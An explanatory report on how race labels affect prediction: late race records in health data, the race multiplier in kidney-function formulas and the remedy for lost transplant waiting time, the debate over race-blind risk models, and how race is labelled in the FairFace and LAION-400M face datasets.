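The study measured rates of illness and care, not the errors of a predictive model. Late labels could also change a model's measured miss rate if the model worked better or worse for the older, sicker patients whose labels came late. A hospital that audits a new model after three months could get a different result a year later, even if neither the model nor its patients had changed.

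Estimating the missing labels from names and addresses helped only partly. Gosciak and colleagues used a version of BISG that includes first names. This method reduced the average error in each group's rate for all six measures, but significantly reduced the error in the gaps between groups for only three. It was much better at identifying Hispanic patients (AUROC 0.94) than American Indian and Alaska Native patients (0.68).

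Practices using different record systems had very different rates of delay, which suggests that better software or registration procedures could shorten the delay. The study excluded about 900,000 patients whose race was never recorded or whose answer the researchers' software could not classify.

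## The race coefficient in the kidney function formula

For more than two decades, the standard formulas for kidney function took race as an input, which none of the Boston risk scores did. If two people of the same age and sex had the same blood test result, the estimate of kidney function was 16% or 21% higher, depending on the version of the formula, for the one labeled Black. A higher estimate could delay a diagnosis, a referral to a specialist or placement on the transplant waiting list.

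In 2021, US laboratories began switching to a formula without race. The effects are unusually easy to study because researchers can measure kidney function directly and compare it with the estimates. The transplant system later credited some Black patients with the waiting time they had lost.

### What the formula estimates

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how many millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted to a standard body size. To measure it, staff inject a substance that the kidneys remove, such as iohexol, and track how quickly it disappears from the blood. This is too slow for routine care, so laboratories report an estimate, the eGFR. They usually calculate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. An eGFR that stays below 60 indicates chronic kidney disease.

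Creatinine levels also depend on a person's muscle mass, diet and medications. A weightlifter and a frail person with equally healthy kidneys can have quite different levels. The formulas include age and sex partly to allow for such differences, and their developers added race for a similar reason.

### Where the multiplier came from

An older formula, MDRD, multiplied Black patients' results by 1.21. In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a more accurate one, which became the most common in the United States, according to NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*. The group pooled data on 8,254 people, just under a third of them Black, from ten studies that had measured GFR directly.

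The researchers used regression to predict measured GFR from creatinine, age, sex and race. Among people with the same creatinine, age and sex, measured GFR was about 16% higher on average in Black participants. The formula therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*.

The confidence interval for that factor ran from 1.144 to 1.170, so the average difference was unlikely to be due to sampling chance. But the regression could not show what caused it. Doctors often attributed it to greater average muscle mass, yet the formula contained no measure of muscle, so a thin Black patient got the same increase as a muscular one.

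The 2009 formula put everyone not classified as Black into a single "non-Black" group, and the data included only about 100 Asian participants. It made no adjustment for Indians, and *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* cites preliminary evidence that it significantly overestimated their kidney function.

### Who decided whether a patient was Black

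In most of the studies, participants reported their own race. In clinics, laboratory reports typically gave two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). The person reading the report then had to choose between them, and might rely on the patient's own answer, the hospital record or a guess. A formula built mostly on self-reported labels could therefore be used with observed ones.

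The formula had no separate value for multiracial patients. A man with one Black parent and one White parent could get a higher result at one clinic than at another, even if his blood had not changed. Sophia Kostelanetz, a doctor who led the effort to drop race from the calculation at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, told Vanderbilt Health that the race variable had never reflected multiracial patients and was a poor proxy for ancestry.

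### One patient, three results

This is the 2009 formula, where Scr is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and ^ means "to the power of":

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

The 2021 formula has the same structure but no race term:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

In both formulas, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The exponent α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men in the 2009 formula, and −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men in the 2021 formula. α affects the result only when creatinine is below κ, because otherwise the "min" term equals 1.

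For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5, which is 3.889 times κ, the 2009 formula gives 141 × 3.889^−1.209 × 0.993^55 = 141 × 0.1936 × 0.6795 = 18.5 if he is not labeled Black. If he is labeled Black, the formula multiplies that result by 1.159, which gives 21.5. The 2021 formula gives 142 × 0.1960 × 0.7103 = 19.8 whatever his race.

These small differences matter because a US patient who is not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant only when eGFR falls to 20 or below. More waiting time means higher priority for a kidney.

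| Formula | eGFR at a creatinine of 3.5 | Can he start to build up waiting time? | Creatinine at which he reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, not Black | 18.5 | Yes | 3.29 |
| 2009, Black | 21.5 | No | 3.72 |
| 2021, any race | 19.8 | Yes | 3.47 |

Under the 2009 formula, a Black man's creatinine level had to be 13% higher than that of a non-Black man of the same age before he began to accrue waiting time for a kidney transplant. The creatinine level that put the non-Black man's eGFR at the threshold of 20 put the Black man's at 23.2. If his eGFR then fell by 3 a year, he would start accruing time about a year later.

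The 2021 formula also changed the creatinine level at which everyone else qualifies. A 55-year-old White man with a creatinine of 3.4 would have qualified under the 2009 formula, which gives an eGFR of 19.2, but not under the 2021 formula, which gives 20.5.

### How accurate is the formula without race?

The CKD-EPI group tested several formulas on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, from 12 other studies. The table shows the median error compared with measured GFR.

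| Formula | Black participants | Other participants | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, with the multiplier simply left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, recalculated without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.5 |

The old formula overestimated Black participants' kidney function, so critics were right that the race multiplier was too large for these participants. But leaving it out underestimated their kidney function by a larger amount. A multiplier of roughly 1.1 would have fitted them best.

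The 2021 formula makes the errors for the two groups more similar in size but does not remove them. The typical error for Black participants is about as large as before, but it now makes their kidneys look worse than they are, instead of better. The error for everyone else has grown. When direction is counted as well as size, the difference between the groups' errors is more than twice what it was with the race multiplier.

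An underestimate of kidney function can help or harm a patient, depending on what the doctor does with it. A Black patient whose eGFR is too low may see a specialist and join the transplant list earlier, but may also get too small a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear, or be turned away as a kidney donor.

All the formulas are imprecise for individuals. At least 85% of estimates were within 30% of the measured value in both groups, but for a true GFR of 20 that range is 14 to 26, which includes all three results for the man in the example. A bias of a few points still matters across thousands of patients because it shifts a whole group's results in the same direction, while random errors partly cancel out.

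The test also provides little evidence about accuracy near the transplant threshold, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30. Most of the errors in the table come from people with much healthier kidneys, so the 2021 formula may not be 3.6 points too low for a Black patient whose true GFR is 20.

#### What cystatin C adds

Cystatin C is a protein that cells throughout the body release and the kidneys remove. Its level in the blood depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does, although inflammation and some other conditions can affect it. CKD-EPI's 2012 formula based on cystatin C alone did not include race and was about as accurate as the creatinine formula.

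The 2012 formula that used both markers included a race multiplier of 1.080, an 8% increase, compared with 1.159, or about 16%, in the creatinine formula. Adding a better marker roughly halved the race adjustment, which is good evidence that the race label was mostly making up for a weakness of creatinine.

In the 2021 test, a formula that used both creatinine and cystatin C without race was more accurate than the new creatinine formula and had smaller differences between the groups. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* notes that cystatin C tests are relatively expensive and not widely available, which is the main obstacle to using the combined formula.

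### The decision to drop race

By 2020 some hospitals had already stopped using the multiplier, and kidney specialists disagreed about whether others should follow. MDedge reports that Andrew Levey, who had helped develop the formulas, and his coauthors called for "a more cautious approach" that would keep estimates accurate without putting any racial group at a disadvantage. They suggested telling patients how the formula used race, accommodating those who did not want to identify themselves by race, and using cystatin C more. Nwamaka Eneanya, a kidney specialist who opposed the multiplier, replied that it was not designed to oppress patients but that nobody had thought through its consequences. Levey and Eneanya both later worked on the 2021 formulas.

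*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that simply deleting the multiplier would raise the share of Black adults with an eGFR below 60 from 5.8% to 10.4%, an increase of 981,038 people. Some of them would have received treatment earlier, and others would have received a diagnosis they did not need.

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force. It compared the options on six criteria, including accuracy, the availability of tests and the consequences for patients, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. According to the National Kidney Foundation's *Removing Race from Diagnosing Kidney Disease and Addressing Health Inequities*, the task force, which included two African American patients, after ten months unanimously recommended the 2021 creatinine formula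 and more use of cystatin C. Every laboratory could adopt the creatinine formula immediately because it used a test they already ran.

Most US laboratories, doctors' offices and hospitals have now switched to the 2021 formula, according to the American Kidney Fund's *eGFR Test Change*, although *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes adoption across health systems as uneven. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations urged pharmacists to use the formula for drug doses too, in place of the Cockcroft-Gault formula. Cockcroft-Gault uses creatinine, age, weight and sex, but not race, so the case for switching here is more about accuracy and consistency than race.

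The professional federation of European laboratories still supports the 2009 formula, but without separate values for Black patients, according to the review *CYSTATIN C*. This keeps the estimates more accurate for most Europeans but gives Black patients the version that was 7.1 points too low in the 2021 test. Neither Europe nor the United States now uses race in the calculation, but the man in the example would get 18.5 in Europe and 19.8 in the United States.

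*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* shows that the choice of formula can reverse the difference in average eGFR between people of African and non-African descent in Europe. With the 2009 formula and its multiplier, participants of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin had an average eGFR 3 to 5 points higher than participants of non-African descent. When the researchers left out the multiplier or used the 2021 formula, it was about 9 to 10 points lower. These are comparisons between estimates, so they do not show which formula was most accurate.

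### Giving back lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US transplant list, banned race-based eGFR calculations in July 2022. The ban helped future candidates, but not Black patients already on the list whose waiting time had started too late. In December the OPTN's board unanimously approved a remedy, which took effect on January 5, 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. Every kidney transplant programme had a year to search its list for affected patients and ask the OPTN to backdate their waiting time.

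According to a sample letter to patients from the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2023), the programme must find, as proof, an old laboratory report with a creatinine result and a race-based eGFR above 20. The eGFR must fall to 20 or below when recalculated without race. For a 55-year-old man whose laboratory used the 2009 formula, recalculating with the 2021 formula would help only if the old eGFR was between 20 and about 21.8.

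#### The remedy needs a race label

Poff (2025) explains in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* that only candidates registered as Black or African American can get waiting time back. The restriction makes sense, since the multiplier applied only to Black patients. But the label on the waiting list may not match the one a doctor used years earlier. A multiracial woman whose doctor treated her as Black when reading her eGFR could get no time back if her transplant programme registered her as White.

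The sample letter includes the patient's race as shown in "our records." If those records miss some Black patients, as the Michigan hospital records did, the error could deprive a patient of years of priority.

When the OPTN reviewed the policy in 2025, some commenters wanted it to require race data that patients had confirmed. The committee in charge declined, saying this went beyond the policy's intent, but agreed that programmes should take care not to exclude people with multi-ethnic backgrounds. Updated rules have applied since September 10, 2025, according to OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025). Each programme must have a written procedure for confirming race, but can choose the method, such as a self-identification form or a note in the medical record.

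#### How many patients gained

Khazanchi, Fleishman and colleagues studied 181,314 adults on the kidney waiting list between January 2022 and June 2025, including 56,344 Black candidates. HCPLive reports that 21,119 candidates, more than a third of the Black candidates, were credited with extra waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years. The average wait for a kidney is three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

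The researchers compared the level and trend of transplant rates before and after the policy began. When it began, the rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% interval 3.5 to 7.0), and the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. Both rates then declined slowly at the same pace.

The policy was not assigned at random, so something else that happened in early 2023 could have contributed to the increase. But the increase occurred only among Black candidates and did not extend to transplants from living donors, who usually give to a particular person regardless of the queue. This suggests that the extra waiting time was responsible.

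Kidneys from deceased donors are scarce, so higher priority for some patients could mean longer waits for others. The study did not detect a fall in transplants among other candidates, but its confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.8 transplants per 1,000 listings to a rise of 0.7, so a small fall remains possible.

#### Who did not gain

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports on 274 Black patients at one hospital who were eligible for extra waiting-time credit on the transplant list. By April 2024, 109 of them had received the credit and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. Of the rest, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and 9 had died.

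Patients without extra time were more likely to have only recent blood tests from dialysis. Someone who first saw a kidney specialist when close to kidney failure would have few earlier results. The remedy therefore works best for people who had regular care, and it does nothing for those who died or became too ill before joining the list. Transplant centres have also varied in how consistently they requested extra time, according to Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*.

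The multiplier also cannot explain most of the racial gap in transplants among people on the list. *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise* found that 75.9% of White candidates received a kidney within five years of joining the list, compared with 58.1% of Black candidates. Hispanic and Asian candidates, whose results the formula never raised, had similar rates to Black candidates, at 58.1% and 56.4%. The multiplier could still have kept Black patients off the list, which these figures would not show. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* concludes that changing the formula is probably not enough to make kidney care equitable.

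### The wider dispute over race-blind prediction

Many other medical tools still use race. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) cites a March 2025 count of 42 risk calculators, five laboratory tests and five medical devices that used race, along with guidance on 15 drugs. More specialties and institutions have since moved away from such tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

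#### What including race is worth

The main argument for keeping race is that leaving out useful information makes predictions worse, often for the groups that reformers want to help. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) examined how much this affects actual decisions, using established risk models for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer that include race. To get a race-blind prediction, they calculated each person's risk as if the person were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian in turn, then averaged the results, weighting each by the group's share of people with the same other risk factors.

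The race-blind predictions were clearly too low for Black people for heart disease and lung cancer, and clearly too high for Asian people for both cancers. Yet nearly everyone would have received the same recommendation. The last two columns of the table show the benefit per 10,000 people after subtracting costs. One unit is the benefit of treating or screening one person who has the disease or will get it.

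| Decision | Risk threshold | Same recommendation with or without race | Benefit of the race-blind model | Extra benefit from including race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins to prevent heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| CT scans for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Including race adds little benefit, partly because it changes few recommendations and partly because the ones it changes are close calls. Doctors set the statin threshold at 7.5% because the benefits and harms are about equal at that level of risk. If a patient's true risk is 8.5% and the race-blind model puts it at 7%, she misses out on statins, but her expected loss is only 0.085 − 0.075 = 0.01. Together, 100 such patients lose as much as one person who needed treatment and missed it. For breast cancer, though, the gain from including race is more than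 4% of the model's total benefit, which is harder to dismiss.

Coots and colleagues assumed that the models with race were correct, so race could only help in their comparison. They also did not train new race-blind models, which might have used other information to make up for some of the loss. Both choices probably make race look more valuable than it is. But they also assumed that catching a disease early is worth the same in every group. If it is worth more in some, race could matter more than the table shows.

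Removing race from a model can still do harm. A 2023 study by Khor, Haupt and colleagues, which Coots and colleagues cite, examined models that predict whether colorectal cancer will return after treatment. Leaving out race made the errors worse for patients from minority groups. Because a missed recurrence can have serious consequences, a hospital should check how errors change for each group before it removes race from a model.

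#### What opponents would use instead

Opponents reply that race predicts illness only because it stands in for other things, such as muscle mass, income, pollution, genes or the quality of earlier care. The Digital Medicine Society argues that personalised care should use the most relevant of these factors instead of broad racial categories. A direct measure would also work for multiracial patients and for people who differ from the average member of their group.

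This is most convincing when someone has found the right measurement. The heart-risk equations that Yan and colleagues tested in California leave out race, and their calibration slopes for Black and White patients were almost identical. But if the real causes are unknown or missing from the data, removing the race label does not add them to the model.

A second objection applies when the data record what doctors did rather than who was ill. Suppose a disease affects 10% of Black patients and 10% of White patients, but doctors diagnose half of the Black cases and four fifths of the White ones. A model that learns from the diagnoses and includes race would estimate the risk at 5% for Black patients and 8% for White ones. With a treatment threshold of 7%, only the White patients would be treated. If a fifth of the patients were Black, a model without race would predict 7.4% for everyone, and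 both groups would get treatment. Coots and colleagues accept that including race can make matters worse in such cases.

#### Which argument fits which formula

The case for replacing race is strongest for formulas that estimate something doctors can measure now. Kidney function is the clearest example, because researchers can compare every estimate with a measured GFR and because cystatin C provides much of the information that the race label used to provide. The same evidence weakens the case for just removing race and relying on creatinine alone, since this leaves a larger gap between the groups' errors.

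Lung function tests raise a different problem. They measure how much air a patient can breathe out, and race changes only the amount doctors expect. The Markup reports that a lower expected capacity for Black people makes it harder for them to join the transplant list. If pollution or poor care has damaged many people's lungs, comparing each patient with others of the same race can make the damage look normal, however accurate the group's average is.

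The argument for including race is stronger for predictions of future disease, because the outcome can't be measured yet and many causes are missing from the data. But Coots and colleagues' results suggest that including race often makes little difference when the prediction informs a decision that doctor and patient make together. A hospital could usually leave race out with little loss, provided it had checked for exceptions such as the colorectal cancer models. The objection about biased data also applies where the outcome depends on doctors' own decisions, as it partly does for the calculator that predicts vaginal birth after a caesarean. A race-free version of that calculator has been available since 2021.

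Accuracy matters much more when a formula rations something scarce, because the threshold then depends on supply and people just below it may need the treatment badly. Coots and colleagues considered a hypothetical in which only people with a heart disease risk above 12% could get statins. The race-blind model gave Black patients a benefit of 533 per 10,000, and including race added about 80 because it gave high-risk Black patients higher priority.

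The kidney formula is also used in rationing transplants, but there the race label moved Black patients *down* the queue because it made their kidneys look healthier. When the waiting time starts matters to a transplant candidate with an eGFR of 21. For such patients, a cystatin C blood test would probably reduce the error more than any further adjustment to the creatinine formula, and it costs very little compared with a year on dialysis.

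## Race labels in face image datasets

Researchers who build face datasets usually collect photographs from the web, so they cannot ask the people pictured their race. Most race labels in these datasets are therefore either observed, meaning that annotators chose them by looking at the photographs, or inferred by a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. Developers use both kinds of label to check whether a product works equally well for different groups.

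### How FairFace got its labels

*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) introduced a dataset of 108,501 faces to address the imbalance in earlier datasets, which consisted mostly of White faces. It remains in use. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of AI models that process images and text, used it because it is balanced and has relatively fine categories.

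Kärkkäinen and Joo adapted the US census categories. They treated Latino as a race, on the grounds that people can judge it from a face. They split Asian into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian and added Middle Eastern, because they thought these groups looked clearly distinct. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders after finding very few examples, so a photograph of someone from either group could enter the final dataset only under a wrong label. The final seven categories were White, Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Middle Eastern.

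Most of FairFace's images came from a public collection of Flickr photographs. Kärkkäinen and Joo first had annotators label 7,125 random faces and used the results to estimate the racial mix of each country's photographs. They then sampled more from countries likely to supply the missing groups. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped taking photographs from the United States and Europe. A US company that tests a product on FairFace's Black faces may therefore be testing it largely on people who live outside the United States.

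Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled the race of each face by eye. If at least two chose the same race, that became the label. If all three differed, three more workers labelled the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the image if the second group did not agree either.

Voting can make an ambiguous face look like a clear case. Suppose half of all workers would call a certain man Latino, 30% would call him White and 20% Middle Eastern. If two matching answers settle the matter in either round, these are the possible outcomes:

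| Label | Workers who would choose it | Chance that it becomes the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Latino | 50% | 59% |
| White | 30% | 25% |
| Middle Eastern | 20% | 12% |
| None, because the image is discarded | | 3% |

His label depends heavily on which workers happened to see the photograph, but a dataset that records only the winning label doesn't show this.

Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a classifier on the first set of labels and ran it on the same images. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), they checked an image themselves when the classifier's label differed from the workers' label. This catches isolated mistakes but can miss consistent ones. If workers regularly labelled Filipino faces as Latino, the classifier would learn to do the same, and nobody would review those images.

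Discarding faces whose race annotators disagree about can also make a face recognition program look more accurate than it is. Suppose annotators disagree about a tenth of all faces, and the program fails on 20% of those and 5% of the rest. Its true failure rate is 6.5%, but a test without the disputed faces would give 5%.

#### How well a classifier reproduces the labels

Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a classifier on FairFace and tested it on photographs from Twitter, news outlets and a study of protests, which Mechanical Turk workers had also labelled. On average, its labels matched the workers' for 93% of White faces and 82% of Black faces, but only 38% of Southeast Asian faces and 25% of Latino faces. A researcher who used it to count Latinos in a set of photographs could put three quarters of them in other groups.

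Combining East Asian and Southeast Asian faces into one "Asian" category hid many of the classifier's errors. It correctly labeled 76% of East Asian faces and 38% of Southeast Asian faces, but its accuracy for the combined category was 88%. The combined figure can be higher than both of the separate ones because labeling a Filipino man East Asian no longer counts as an error.

The paper describes the classifier's accuracy as consistent across racial groups. This is a fair description of its gender predictions, which were 87% to 99% accurate across the 14 combinations of race and gender, but it does not apply to its race predictions.

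### Do different datasets mean the same thing by "White"?

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, compared FairFace with BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, three other datasets that researchers use to study bias. All four have White, Black, Asian and South Asian categories, once FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian groups are merged. Khan and Fu trained a separate classifier on 80% of the faces in each dataset, so that each would learn how that dataset's annotators assigned race. They then gave the four classifiers the same photographs.

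| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on new images from the same dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 86% | 81% |
| BFW | 90% | 72% |
| RFW | 93% | 81% |
| LAOFIW | 81% | 76% |

The classifiers had clearly learned something in common, but each was less accurate, on average, on the other three datasets than on its own. However, the FairFace classifier did slightly better on RFW than on FairFace, and the LAOFIW classifier did slightly better on both BFW and RFW than on LAOFIW. BFW and RFW contain several photographs of each person, which may have made their own tests easier.

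Two classifiers might disagree because the annotators of their datasets followed different rules, or because one classifier's training data included no similar faces. To find out which, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Although these classifiers were trained on much less data, those from the same dataset usually agreed more than the four original classifiers did. Khan and Fu concluded that the datasets' annotators had followed different rules.

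The test does not settle this, because the three classifiers learned from random thirds of the same dataset. If the dataset contains almost no Ethiopians, each third will contain almost none too, and the classifiers could make the same guess about an Ethiopian face just because their training data lacked the same people.

#### Agreement by category

Khan and Fu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

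κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. If raters agree 70% of the time and would agree 25% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. Kappa depends on how common each label is, so small differences in kappa between categories mean little.

| Category | Average kappa | Range across the four datasets |
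|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| Asian | 0.73 | 0.58 to 0.81 |
| South Asian | 0.65 | 0.60 to 0.73 |
| White | 0.62 | 0.44 to 0.75 |

In every category, agreement was lowest on FairFace's photographs. Those photographs may show a wider range of people, or they may be harder to classify, since FairFace accepted faces as small as 50 by 50 pixels.

The disagreements were concentrated on particular people rather than particular photographs. For each person in BFW and RFW, Khan and Fu calculated how often the classifiers chose that person's most common label across their photographs. Someone with 25 photographs received 100 predictions, and if 90 were "White", the score was 0.9. Every category included many people with high scores and many with low ones. If bad lighting or odd angles had caused most of the disagreement, it would have been spread more evenly across people.

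#### The test with ethnic groups

Khan and Fu suspected that the classifiers agreed about Black faces because all four datasets contained a narrow range of Black people. To test this, they collected photographs of eight ethnic groups, choosing two groups from distant parts of each region.

| Region | Group with more agreement | Group with less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian: 0.89 (46 faces) | Ethiopian: 0.58 (49 faces) |
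| Europe | Icelandic: 0.94 (27 faces) | Sardinian: 0.49 (36 faces) |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean: 0.96 (34 faces) | Filipino: 0.47 (32 faces) |
| South Asia | Bengali: 0.70 (47 faces) | Balochi: 0.35 (27 faces) |

The classifiers agreed almost perfectly about Koreans and Icelanders but often disagreed about Filipinos and Sardinians. Among people labelled White, they were most likely to agree about those who were blond. Khan and Fu took this as evidence that the categories partly encode stereotypes. They suggested that the datasets might draw heavily on photographs from the United States, where most Black people's ancestors came from West or Central Africa. This explanation fits FairFace less well, because its developers stopped adding US photographs partway through building it.

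"Stereotype" may also be too strong a word. Any category has typical and borderline members, and classifiers would agree more about the typical ones even if the annotators had no stereotype in mind. The Balochi, who live mainly in Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan, might have fitted a Middle Eastern category, which the classifiers could not choose. The samples were small, and the photographs came from lists of public figures, festivals and travel photographers, so clothing and lighting may have differed between groups too.

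Even so, the results are a good reason not to judge a dataset's diversity by counting its categories. A dataset could be one quarter Black and contain no Ethiopians, and a company that tested its product on that dataset would learn little about how the product works for Ethiopians.

#### What agreement cannot show

None of the four datasets had self-reported labels, so Khan and Fu could measure the classifiers' agreement but not their accuracy. All four classifiers could label a Dominican man Black even if he would not describe himself that way. Testing accuracy would require photographs of people who had stated their own race, ideally with the option to choose more than one.

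The classifiers also failed to reproduce between 7% and 19% of the annotators' labels, even on their own datasets. The annotators may have used clothes or surroundings as clues, while the classifiers were given only cropped faces. Some of the measured disagreement between datasets could therefore come from the classifiers rather than the annotators.

### When models assign the labels

The largest image datasets are too big for people to label by hand. LAION-400M contains about 400 million images from the web with their captions, and developers have used it to train CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with text. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find people in the dataset's images and label their apparent gender and race. After dropping the people who appeared smallest, they had 199.9 million cropped images.

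They used almost the same seven race categories as FairFace and produced the labels in four steps:

1. They searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms linked to each category, and took a million crops per category from the matching images.
2. Three multimodal models, which can process both images and text, each chose one category for every crop or answered that the race was unclear.
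3. The researchers kept a crop only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested.
4. They trained a classifier on 20,000 of these crops per category, along with crops that the models had all called unclear, and used it to label all 199.9 million.

The third step kept 33.5% of the crops for the Black category but only 2.7% for the Latino one. Part of this difference came from the search terms. The countries for the Latino category included Jamaica, Haiti and Barbados, where most people are Black, and a caption that mentions Mexico might describe a German tourist. The filter also removed any face that even one of the three models did not classify as Latino, so the classifier was trained only on the faces that were easiest for the models to classify that way.

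The filter also makes the new classifier look more accurate than it probably is. The table shows the share of each group that each classifier labelled correctly in its own tests.

| Category | FairFace classifier, outside photographs | LAION classifier, filtered test images |
|---|---|---|
| White | 93% | 87% |
| Black | 82% | 91% |
| East Asian | 76% | 86% |
| Middle Eastern | 74% | 92% |
| South Asian or Indian | 61% | 89% |
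| Southeast Asian | 38% | 84% |
| Latino | 25% | 91% |

The LAION test images had passed the same filter as the training images, so the test left out most of the people who were hard to classify. The 91% accuracy for Latinos applies to crops like those that passed the filter, and is weak evidence of accuracy on the millions the filter removed.

For a more informative check, two people labelled 648 images, chosen to cover all the categories that the classifier had assigned. On average, the classifier agreed with each person almost as well as the two people agreed with each other (kappa of 0.638 compared with 0.654), which is a good result if the goal is to imitate human judgement. The two people often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian.

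#### What changes without human annotators

A classifier applies the same rule to every image, while different workers may judge the same face differently. It can also label a face unclear, whereas FairFace's final labels always name a race. The LAION classifier labeled more than half of the crops unclear, and used that label more often than the human annotators did. Any comparison of racial groups in LAION-400M based on these labels therefore leaves out most of the people in the dataset.

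Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who judge independently. Models trained on similar web images may share the same mistakes, and voting cannot remove a mistake they all make. Girrbach and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by choosing models with different language components and training data. They also limit access to the race labels and the classifier because someone could use them for surveillance.

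Multiracial people have no category in either dataset. In FairFace, an image of a man with a Black mother and a White father gets whichever label wins the vote, or is dropped. The LAION prompt called for a single race, so the models would label him Black, White, something else or unclear. Mickel cites research showing that models label multiracial people as members of a minority group more often than as members of the majority. An audit that relied on such labels would probably count him only as Black.

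#### What the audit found

About 28% of all the crops showed White people, roughly four times as many as showed Black people, the next largest group. The true share is probably higher, because the classifier was more likely to label a person "unclear" if they were White.

Girrbach and colleagues then looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "terrorist", "suspect" and "arrest". They compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset. The share was about three times as large for Middle Eastern people, about one and a half times as large for Black people, and 22% smaller for both White and East Asian people.

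A caption containing the word "arrest" could accompany a photograph of a police officer or a protest, so not everyone in these images is an alleged criminal. The labelling method may also have inflated the result for Middle Eastern people. The classifier is given an image of the whole person, and the researchers found that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing. If the race classifier learned to associate military dress with the Middle East, it would label more people in war photographs as Middle Eastern, and captions of such photographs often mention violence.

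The audit also tested whether models pick up bias from their training data, but it found a clear answer only for gender. For more than 2,000 words describing people, such as "sailor", Girrbach and colleagues calculated how often the matching images showed women rather than men. They then measured how strongly CLIP models linked each word with women, and how often Stable Diffusion, an image generator, drew a woman when asked to show the person described. A straight-line relationship with gender bias in the training data explained about 60% to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias. The Stable Diffusion models had trained on a larger, related dataset, which the researchers expected to be similar to the audited one.

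The same analysis was inconclusive for race because too few of the words appeared often enough with non-White people. The audit therefore provides evidence of racial associations in the training data, but not of how far they pass into the models.

### Whether to replace the categories

In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes proposed replacing race labels with groups that a program finds in patterns of segregation. They argued that sorting people by race into different neighbourhoods, schools and jobs perpetuates racial inequality, because the unequal results reinforce the racial categories. A system that treated segregated groups alike could weaken this cycle without assigning anyone a race.

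The most basic measure of segregation is the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of White and Black residents in district *i*, and W and B are the totals for the whole area. If a town has two districts, and 90% of its White residents but 20% of its Black residents live in the first, D is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. D is 0 when both groups are spread across the districts in the same way, and 1 when they never share a district.

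This index needs race labels. Benthall and Haynes instead propose giving a program information about people's appearance, social class and national origin, and having it find the features that separate people by neighbourhood or social network. Developers would then use the resulting groups in place of race to check or correct a system for unfairness. Benthall and Haynes sketched the method but did not test it.

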